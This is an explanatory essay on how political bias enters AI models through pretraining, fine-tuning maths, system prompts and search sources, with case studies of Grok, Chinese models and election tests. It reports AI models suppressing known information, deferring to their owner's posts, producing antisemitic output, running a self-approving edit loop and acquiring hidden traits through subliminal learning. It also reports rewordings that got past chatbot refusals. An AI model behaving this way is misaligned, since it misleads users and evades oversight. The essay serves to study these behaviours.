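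Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, resembles the first half of the plan. According to Fortune, Musk said Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page and determines "what is true, partially true or false, or missing". But Prospect describes Grok itself as heavily dependent on Wikipedia for training data, as nearly all large models are.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 per cent of Grokipedia's articles were derived from Wikipedia under an open licence. These were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals, and the rest were 77 per cent similar. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable by the standards of Wikipedia's editors and an outside rating. Wikipedia's editors are not neutral judges of a rival, but Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34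 times, though these were a tiny fraction of its sources. Wikipedia cited neither site.

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared articles on heavily edited subjects. The published version covers 17,790 pairs of articles. According to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*, Grokipedia's articles were longer, had fewer references per 1,000 words, and differed ideologically in their sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research that found both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects from the left, with Grokipedia modestly further right.

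Koch and Posztos compared the biographies of American politicians. They used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers also had an ideology score from voting records, which runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, the average difference between the two encyclopedias was

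shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score.

The paper concludes that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, but its formula supports only part of this. Relative to Wikipedia, a Republican with a voting score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves less than 0.05 to the left. Someone at zero also moves right. Grokipedia therefore does stretch the spectrum, but more to the right than to the left, at least if zero on the voting scale is a fair midpoint and Wikipedia a fair baseline.

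The researchers found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. They acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing his positions, and that another company's model might have written the biographies the same way. Attributing the pattern to Musk's views would therefore require a comparison between models.

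Grokipedia has few independent checks on such patterns. By early 2026 Grok was both proposing and approving most changes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August. The page on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June.

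Other AI systems use Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a count of about 356,000 citations by chatbots and AI search tools as of March 2026, compared with some 25 million for Wikipedia. A citation shows that a system found the page when it answered, not that it trained on the page. It is unclear whether any model's training data includes Grokipedia, but crawlers could easily have collected some of its more than six million public articles. Researchers could check by adapting the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used. They would collect phrases that appear only in Grokipedia, turn off web search, and see whether newer models can finish them.

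## How fine-tuning carries views into a model

Fine-tuning can weaken a view that a model learned in pretraining, as it did with the planted preference for Boeing over Airbus. It can also introduce views, because somebody has to choose which answers it trains the model to give.

Suppose a user asks whether her city should adopt rent control. Answer A recommends it, and answer B sets out the arguments on both sides. In its guidelines, the developer may tell raters to prefer answers like B on political questions. If the developer asks only for the more helpful answer, a rater who favours rent control may well choose A.

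Developers also use AI graders, language models that receive the guidelines and both answers and choose the better answer. An AI grader costs less than a person and applies the guidelines more consistently. But when a hundred people with different politics apply a vague rule, their leanings may partly cancel out, while a single grader that leans one way will do so in every comparison.

### From choices to rewards

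The reward model turns these choices into a number, or reward, for each answer. The usual method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. The training program uses the same penalty as in pretraining, −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If 60 per cent of raters choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the formula gives 0.6, which happens when

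*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the original model. Without that limit, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well but that no rater would like. Training therefore tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ original model).

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved. It is the average of ln(tuned probability / original probability) over the tuned model's answers, so it is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. The developer sets the penalty weight, β. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when comparing two answers, which gives

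new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β).

With a commonly used β of 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. The same result applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that pursues the same objective without a separate reward model (Tam, *The Neutral Mask*, 2026).

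### How a modest majority becomes near-unanimity

The multiplier in this example also equals (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), or 1.5 to the power of 10. A β of 1 would reproduce the raters' split, and any smaller value would exaggerate it. The table shows how often the tuned model would give answer A if the original model gave it half the time.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
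| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

This exaggeration is useful when the minority is wrong. If 60 per cent of hurried raters recognise a correct answer about the boiling point of water, the model can end up more reliable than the people who trained it. But the formula works the same way whatever the raters' reasons for choosing A. If 60 per cent of them share a misconception, the model will repeat it 98 per cent of the time. If they disagree because their values differ, as they might about rent control, the view of the other 40 per cent almost disappears from the model's answers.

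Small changes to the guidelines can therefore have large effects. If a guideline led one in six of A's supporters to choose B, the raters would be evenly split, and the model would give A 50 per cent of the time instead of 98. Hiring a slightly different group of raters could have the same effect.

These figures assume that the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the best solution. In practice, training often stops earlier, so the exaggeration may be smaller. The result also depends on how often the original model gave A. If it did so only 10 per cent of the time, the same training would raise that to about 86 per cent. A reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so what raters liked in answers about rent control may affect answers about taxes.

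How a reward model scores answers depends partly on the base model the developer built it from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on each base, using the same source and amount of rating data for both. Two developers could therefore use the same guidelines and raters but reward different answers because they started from different base models.

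### Whose opinions tuned models express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put about 1,500 questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of different groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of models tuned on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. One of OpenAI's tuned models gave President Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, far above the real figure.

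According to the formula, that result could have come from raters who approved of Biden by a modest majority or almost unanimously. OpenAI did not publish the ratings, so outsiders can't tell which. All these models are now obsolete. Fine-tuning also isn't always the main source of a model's opinions. In the later study of open training data, OLMo 3 already had most of its pattern of policy positions before fine-tuning.

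In 2023, David Rozado showed that changing a model's opinions can be cheap by fine-tuning an OpenAI model on right-leaning answers for less than 300 dollars in computing costs. He called the result RightWingGPT. His paper *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a left-leaning version and one meant to reduce polarisation, and each scored roughly where he had intended on political questionnaires. The questionnaires mostly measure opinions, so they don't show whether the training also changed the models' answers to factual questions.

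### What tuning changes inside a model

A developer can also use fine-tuning to make a model less partisan. To see what this does inside the model, Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta tuned it. Meta had used example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) and rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers and trains the model on the best.

Tam had already trained a probe on the tuned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party. At layer 18 it separated the parties well, with an AUROC of 0.935. Positive scores indicated Republican and negative scores Democratic. Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, some about politics and others about subjects such as cooking steak, and scored their activations with the probe.

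| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Range | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning also changed the text the model produced. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but called access to abortion "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the Medicare proposal and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The base model was therefore partisan in both directions, often completing a sentence as its typical writer would.

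Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Tam read the tweets that activated each feature most strongly and identified five features that represented political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These features were sometimes active in the base model but were inactive in the tuned model on all 84 prompts.

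In a further experiment, Tam strengthened some features while the models wrote. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described what they were designed to do. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to what the model writes.

The change in the text is clear, but the internal evidence is weaker. The base model's highest and lowest scores come from two prompts that name political organisations, the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU, and these account for much of its range. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to extremes, also fell by about 70 per cent. But Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model and acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as political leanings. Tuning also reduced the number of different features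 active across all 84 prompts from 706 to 244, so it may have made the model's activations more uniform in general.

The five political features were rarely active in the base model, so their inactivity after tuning is also a smaller change than it sounds. One of them responded to six prompts, three of which were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tuning can't have cut the connection completely, because in earlier work Tam changed the tuned model's stance by pushing its activations along the whole partisan direction instead of along a single feature.

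The study covers one small model, and a developer that wanted its model to have a distinctive political voice would presumably get a different result. In Llama, tuning made balanced answers the default but left the model able to write partisan ones. That could help explain why chatbots that give a neutral answer to a neutral question still shift towards a user's political views during a conversation.

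### Views inherited from another model

Developers often fine-tune on answers that another model wrote, because this costs less than paying people to write them. The new model can pick up the older one's views. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) reports that the American company NVIDIA lists data generated with Chinese developers' models among the fine-tuning data for its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't show whether that data included answers about Taiwan. If it did, Bolt would have learned from those answers too.

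*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning, using answers written by its own model, R1. DeepSeek's version showed signs of censorship and appeared to have memorised responses that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Since both versions share the same pretraining, the difference must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards.

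A developer could look for political answers in such data and remove them, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this may not be enough. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the obsession, and could answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

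Nobody reading the numbers would guess that training on them could make a model prefer cats. But Cloud and colleagues generally found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, so a developer that trains on the output of a different company's model has less reason to worry. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect also depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers that retrain all of a model's weights may avoid it. A political outlook also involves many more answers than a favourite animal does, so these experiments are a reason to test for inherited political views rather than evidence that models have them.

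### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

Chinese models are the best-studied case of political restrictions that developers appear to have added on purpose. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. Most of the questions concerned events, people and subjects that China's government is known to censor. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

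When researchers asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with between 6 and 10 per cent for the American models the researchers checked. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM both had a rate of 8.3 per cent, within the American range. BaiChuan refused most of the questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

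Some of the errors would mislead a user more than a refusal would. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer explained how the Chinese government manages the internet without mentioning that it blocks foreign sites. A user new to these subjects might not notice the error or the omission.

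Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused questions simply because they had learned from censored text. If that were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups was also much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions, which general weaknesses in the Chinese models would have affected too.

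These comparisons make deliberate restriction the most likely explanation, especially since Chinese law requires companies to limit political content. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before those rules took effect in August 2023. But one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM may have refused less because it came from a university instead. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

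### Where the restriction lies

Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so a refusal could have come from the model or from a filter around it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of both in Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. The server returned an error code instead of an answer when asked whether Taiwan is a country, which suggests a filter. In reply to other questions, the model wrote that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China".

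Researchers can rule out a company's filter as the cause of censorship by running an open model on their own computers. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and gave them to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, which clearly refused only 13. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censors them, so any other model was likely to refuse fewer, but such a wide gap still suggests that restrictions differ a lot between Chinese models. Some of R1's restrictions may come from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, since the company said it reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1 (quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*).

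R1 often has the information it leaves out of its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's answers with the reasoning it writes before them, on the 99 topics it censored most often. For nearly all of these topics, the reasoning contained more words related to the topic than the answer did. Reasoning tends to repeat the question, which accounts for some of the difference, but the result still suggests that R1 learned the information and was trained to withhold it.

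Two studies of models' activations also place the restriction inside the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found that the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 diverge on prompts about sensitive Chinese politics. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a feature, labelled "Chinese government alignment", in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

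If fine-tuning added the restriction, more fine-tuning should be able to remove it. The American search company Perplexity tried this with R1 and released the result as R1 1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company used about 300 censored topics and 40,000 prompts. Perplexity's *R1 1776* says the company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples and found that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

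These are the company's own results. Perplexity also calls the new answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but it didn't disclose the source of its training answers, so outsiders can't check what replaced the Chinese government's version. The change may not be fully stable. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 resisted censorship, but that some refusals matching the Communist Party's positions returned in a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

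Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove the official position. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared a recent Qwen model with a version that someone else had edited to stop its refusals. Asked 27 times about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the original refused 23 times and the edited version never did. The edited version was also much more likely to affirm that the army had fired on civilians and to reject the claim that it hadn't.

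The edited model's answers about Taiwan changed less. Beijing claims the island but has never governed it. When asked whether Taiwan is under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic of China, the edited model still answered yes 70 per cent of the time in English and 89 per cent in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Those figures fell to 32 and 5 per cent when Ko called the island "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". The island's government is the same under either name, so the model's answers depended more on the wording than on the facts.

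Some of this may come from pretraining. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, Ko found that pages about Taiwan in Simplified characters were 3.7 times as likely to use Beijing's terms as pages in Traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan. NVIDIA's Bolt showed a similar split, although its developer is American. It gave a 91 per cent probability that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the statement was in Simplified characters, and 6 per cent when it was in Traditional characters. The script made almost no difference for matching statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

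Bolt also seems to show an effect of fine-tuning. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, it usually replied only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. It never did this in English. Because the reply names NVIDIA, Bolt probably learned it from the company's own fine-tuning data. Editing the model to stop refusals did not remove this reply.

Ko's test treats Taiwan's constitution as the reference for correct answers. That is itself a position on the island's status, but who governs Taiwan doesn't depend on it. All four models were also heavily quantised to run on a home computer, and the return of refusals in R1 1776 suggests that quantisation can change political answers. The pattern still agrees with *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which describes R1's censorship as neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core"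 nor a permanent part of the model. A tester who checked only for refusals would have called the edited Qwen uncensored and missed its false answers about who governs Taiwan.

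## How instructions and sources steer a deployed model

A developer can change a chatbot's answers much faster through its system prompt or its search sources than through fine-tuning. xAI's Grok is the best-documented case because it replies publicly on X, xAI has published many of its prompts, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, complains openly about answers he dislikes.

### Early answers and an unauthorised edit

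xAI launched Grok in 2023, and Musk and his supporters have often found its answers too "woke" since then, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) reports tests of 24 language models, including Grok, in which all of them gave largely progressive answers. That is what one would expect if xAI had trained Grok on much the same web text as its competitors. Musk also blamed the training data, but replacing it is slow and expensive, and most of the changes that followed were edits to the prompt.

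In May 2025, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. xAI said that an employee had changed the system prompt without permission, and it began publishing the prompts so that outsiders could check them. The explanation fits what users saw, because a system prompt accompanies every question. An instruction about South Africa can therefore affect an answer about baseball, whereas a view learned from training text normally comes up only when the subject does. The explanation also implies that one person was able to bypass the company's review and rewrite a public chatbot's instructions.

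### The prompts of July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that The Decoder says multiple studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By early July, xAI had added the instructions described earlier about biased media and "politically incorrect" claims.

Grok's replies changed within days. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI-education non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt.

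Other replies were antisemitic. *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an MS NOW opinion column, describes a user who asked Grok whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok said yes and named Jewish executives, although before the update it had criticised "antisemitic myths" in a reply on the same subject. It also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

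xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect. It said that for about 16 hours, outdated code had led Grok to imitate posts by X users, including extremist ones, and that the language model itself was not to blame. Critics pointed to the published prompt. That prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, so either Grok ignored the condition or something unpublished contributed. Willison's discovery that the published history lacked a sentence xAI had blamed makes the second possibility more likely.

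Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. WBUR (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a danger he often warns about. People can reasonably disagree about the question, but the facts had not changed overnight. However, a chatbot's answers vary by chance, so one pair of answers is weak evidence of what an edit did.

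### Searching for the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 the same month, and users soon noticed that it was looking up what Musk thought. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. As The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports, Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its written reasoning was that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*, and it answered "Israel". Grok made similar searches when users asked about abortion and immigration, but not when one asked for the best type of mango.

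The published prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a contentious question, but no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's explanation is that Grok had information linking itself to xAI and xAI to Musk, and treated his views as a guide to its own. Grok's responses to different wordings support this explanation. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok compared a range of sources and set out arguments for and against. There is no obvious source for Grok's own opinion, and its owner's posts were a convenient substitute.

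Grok's behaviour varied. Two other people got the same result as Willison, but a fourth saw it search for its own previously reported stances and answer "Palestine".

By 13 July, xAI had added an instruction that Grok should not base its preferences on public statements by its developers, especially Musk. The company said that relying on such statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". It therefore accepted the critics' main point and treated the new instruction as a stopgap, which makes sense if the behaviour came from training.

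A related habit was still visible in January 2026, in a CivAI demonstration described in The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*. Models chose their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. Grok 4.1 Fast chose Musk in all ten runs, and one reason it gave was that he founded and leads the company that built it. The older Grok 3 chose Gandhi, as did nearly every other model. Grok 4.1 Fast's choice fits Willison's explanation, although a favourite person is not a matter of truth.

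### One model under successive prompts

On X, xAI could change the model, its search tools and its prompt in the same week, so users could not tell which change had altered an answer. In 2025 the *New York Times* separated these effects by sending Grok 41 political questions through its API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. With each question, reporters supplied one of the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, which recreated Grok's earlier behaviour.

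The model and the questions stayed the same, so if the reporters asked enough times to average out chance, any consistent difference in the answers must have come from the prompt.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it replied that data suggested the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Whichever answer is better, new evidence about political violence didn't cause the change. The July answer doesn't contradict the claim that had annoyed Musk, because one side could commit more violent acts while the other killed more people.

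According to FlowingData (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, tossing a coin for each would produce at least 21 moves to the right about 16 per cent of the time. The counts are therefore better evidence that the prompts changed Grok's answers on particular subjects than that they moved its politics to the right overall.

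The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This supports The Decoder's conclusion that the public Grok's slant came from xAI's editorial choices. But the reporters could test only the prompts they had, and each update changed several sentences at once. To find out which sentence mattered, a tester would have to remove them one at a time.

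xAI maintains that it is removing bias from Grok. In early 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "engineered to pursue maximum truth", unlike its competitors. The prompt-swap method can't refute this, because it measures how far answers move and not whether they become more accurate. xAI could support its claim by showing that a new prompt raised the share of correct answers on questions whose answers both sides accept.

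404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the instructions for a conspiracy theorist character, which told the model to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Someone who picks such a character probably wants entertainment, but the instructions direct the model to do the opposite of seeking truth.

### Scoring one fringe claim

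*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tested how much a model's assessment of a scientific claim depends on how the user accesses the model. The test statement followed the reasoning of Frank Salter, an author popular on the far right. It began with accepted biology about why animals help their relatives, then concluded that ethnic groups have genetic interests that immigration harms. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject the conclusion, because ethnic groups are not extended families in the sense the theory needs. The researchers asked each model, usually 15 to 30 times, to rate the statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100.

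Two other statements served as controls. Every model's average score was between 95 and 100 for a basic fact about evolution, and between 0 and 5 for a long-refuted theory of inheritance. Any differences on Salter's claim were therefore not due to general ignorance of biology.

In late November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 Fast gave the claim average scores of 75 and 70 through the API. These versions mattered most because they powered the default Grok on X. With reasoning turned on, so that the model worked through the question before answering, the scores fell to about 51 and 54. Grok 3 and the full Grok 4 gave 30 and 24. The models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranged from 15 to 45, a narrower spread than among xAI's own models. xAI therefore probably had not built one view of the claim into every model.

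The researchers also put the question to the web versions, which most people use.

| Model and date | Average through the API | Average on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, late October to early November 2025 | 25 | 33, ranging from 10 to 92 |
| Grok 4, 8–11 November 2025 | 25 | 71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, late November 2025 | 75 | 72 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75 | 5.5 (13 of 15 answers were 0) |
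| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, February 2026 | 49 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, February 2026 | 15 | 17 |

Early in November, the web version of Grok 4's scores changed from erratic to consistently high, while its API score stayed the same. xAI documented no change, but on 7 November Musk reposted a claim that the company was updating Grok's system prompts. A new prompt could explain the higher scores. But the web version's new score of 71 nearly matches Grok 4 Fast's API score, so xAI may have switched web users to that model. The study's data can't show which explanation is correct.

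Scarso and colleagues think the February zeros were a malfunction. They came without any reasoning, and one reply gave 40 and then added 0. Someone using only the web version might have concluded that xAI had corrected the problem, but programmers building on the same model were still getting 75.

Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs, saying that a number would lend it credibility, but it always gave a rating of 25 through the API. Later Claude models didn't refuse and rated it 15. The researchers consider refusal the most defensible response and regret that it disappeared. A low score with reasons seems more useful, though, because a reader who has just seen the claim on X would learn why it is wrong.

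The study tested only one fringe claim, and the claim's accurate opening may have raised the scores. That opening could justify a score somewhat above zero, but 75 is hard to defend when the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Forcing a choice of candidate

Before the November 2026 US midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers asked the models through the API whom to vote for and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

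| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with web search | Republican in 92% of answers | Democrat in 97% of answers |
| Sources it often used | Ballotpedia and other nonpartisan sites, X (41% of answers), a Christian conservative voter guide (39%), Turning Point Action (23%) | Wikipedia, Associated Press, Axios, Reddit |
| Issues it searched for more | Immigration, taxes, crime, energy | Healthcare, abortion |
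| Candidates it searched for | More often both | More often the Democrat, sometimes overlooking the Republican |
| Choice without search, 30 races | No choice in 27, Democrat in 3 | Democrat in 24, Republican in 1, no choice in 5 |

Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races, and local opinion made only some difference to their picks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to pick a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment, so what it found about individual candidates had some effect.

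Parikh ran the test without search at the request of the news site TechCrunch. He concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while for Grok "it really is the search pattern". The first conclusion is well supported, because without search GPT chose the Democrat in 24 of the 25 races where it made a choice (96 per cent), almost the same share as with search.

The conclusion about Grok is less secure. Without search, Grok almost always declined to choose, and the three choices it made are too few to show a lean. Search clearly supplied the material for its Republican choices, but something also led Grok to search for crime and immigration rather than healthcare, possibly its weights or its instructions. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens, probably around 900 words, that the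 researchers could neither see nor remove. This hidden text may only explain how to use the search tool, or it may include instructions on which sources to prefer. Turning off search and giving each model the pages the other had found would show how much the sources matter.

Grok's Republican lean may be recent, or it may depend on the question. According to the conservative site PJ Media (2025), conservatives complained in November 2025 that Grok was recommending Democrats when people sent it sample ballots. The site's own writer got no specific recommendation for Virginia. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports a 2026 *Washington Post* test in which Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33 per cent.

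OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. It said this "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. Grok's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, did not comment by TechCrunch's deadline. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined when the researchers asked the same direct question. Parikh replied that simple rewordings bypassed the refusals and produced largely the same choices.

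OpenAI had earlier told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. That figure could be correct even if GPT chooses Democrats 97 per cent of the time, since few people insist that it name a candidate. In a Pew survey, 8 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40 per cent of those, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote. Parikh is more worried about general conversations, such as those about which issues matter most in a race, where the same preferences could affect an answer that names no candidate.

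### A source for election season

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the ChatGPT app in the accounts of real users from five states with close Senate races. The participants named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked which candidate suited it. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) compares the answers from before the November election with those from the week after.

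Before the election, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 2 of 576 answers, which supports OpenAI's reply to Convovo. It cited Democracy Works, a provider of voting information that OpenAI had built into the app, in 78 per cent of its answers to requests for voting advice. After the election, it never cited Democracy Works and suggested a candidate, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers.

The change suggests that OpenAI handled election questions differently during the campaign than afterwards. But the results are preliminary and can't show that the source caused the restraint. OpenAI might have relaxed an instruction at the same time. The researchers also had to change their wording, and asking whom one *should have* voted for is less sensitive because the answer can no longer affect the vote.

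### Japan's open and closed websites

A chatbot's sources also depend on what publishers allow it to read. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) examines this through an experiment run in the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election campaign. Miyazaki and Hall queried five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 36,300 invented voter profiles. Each profile gave a sex, a region and an urban or rural home, and most also stated a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The models could search the web and had to recommend one of 11 parties.

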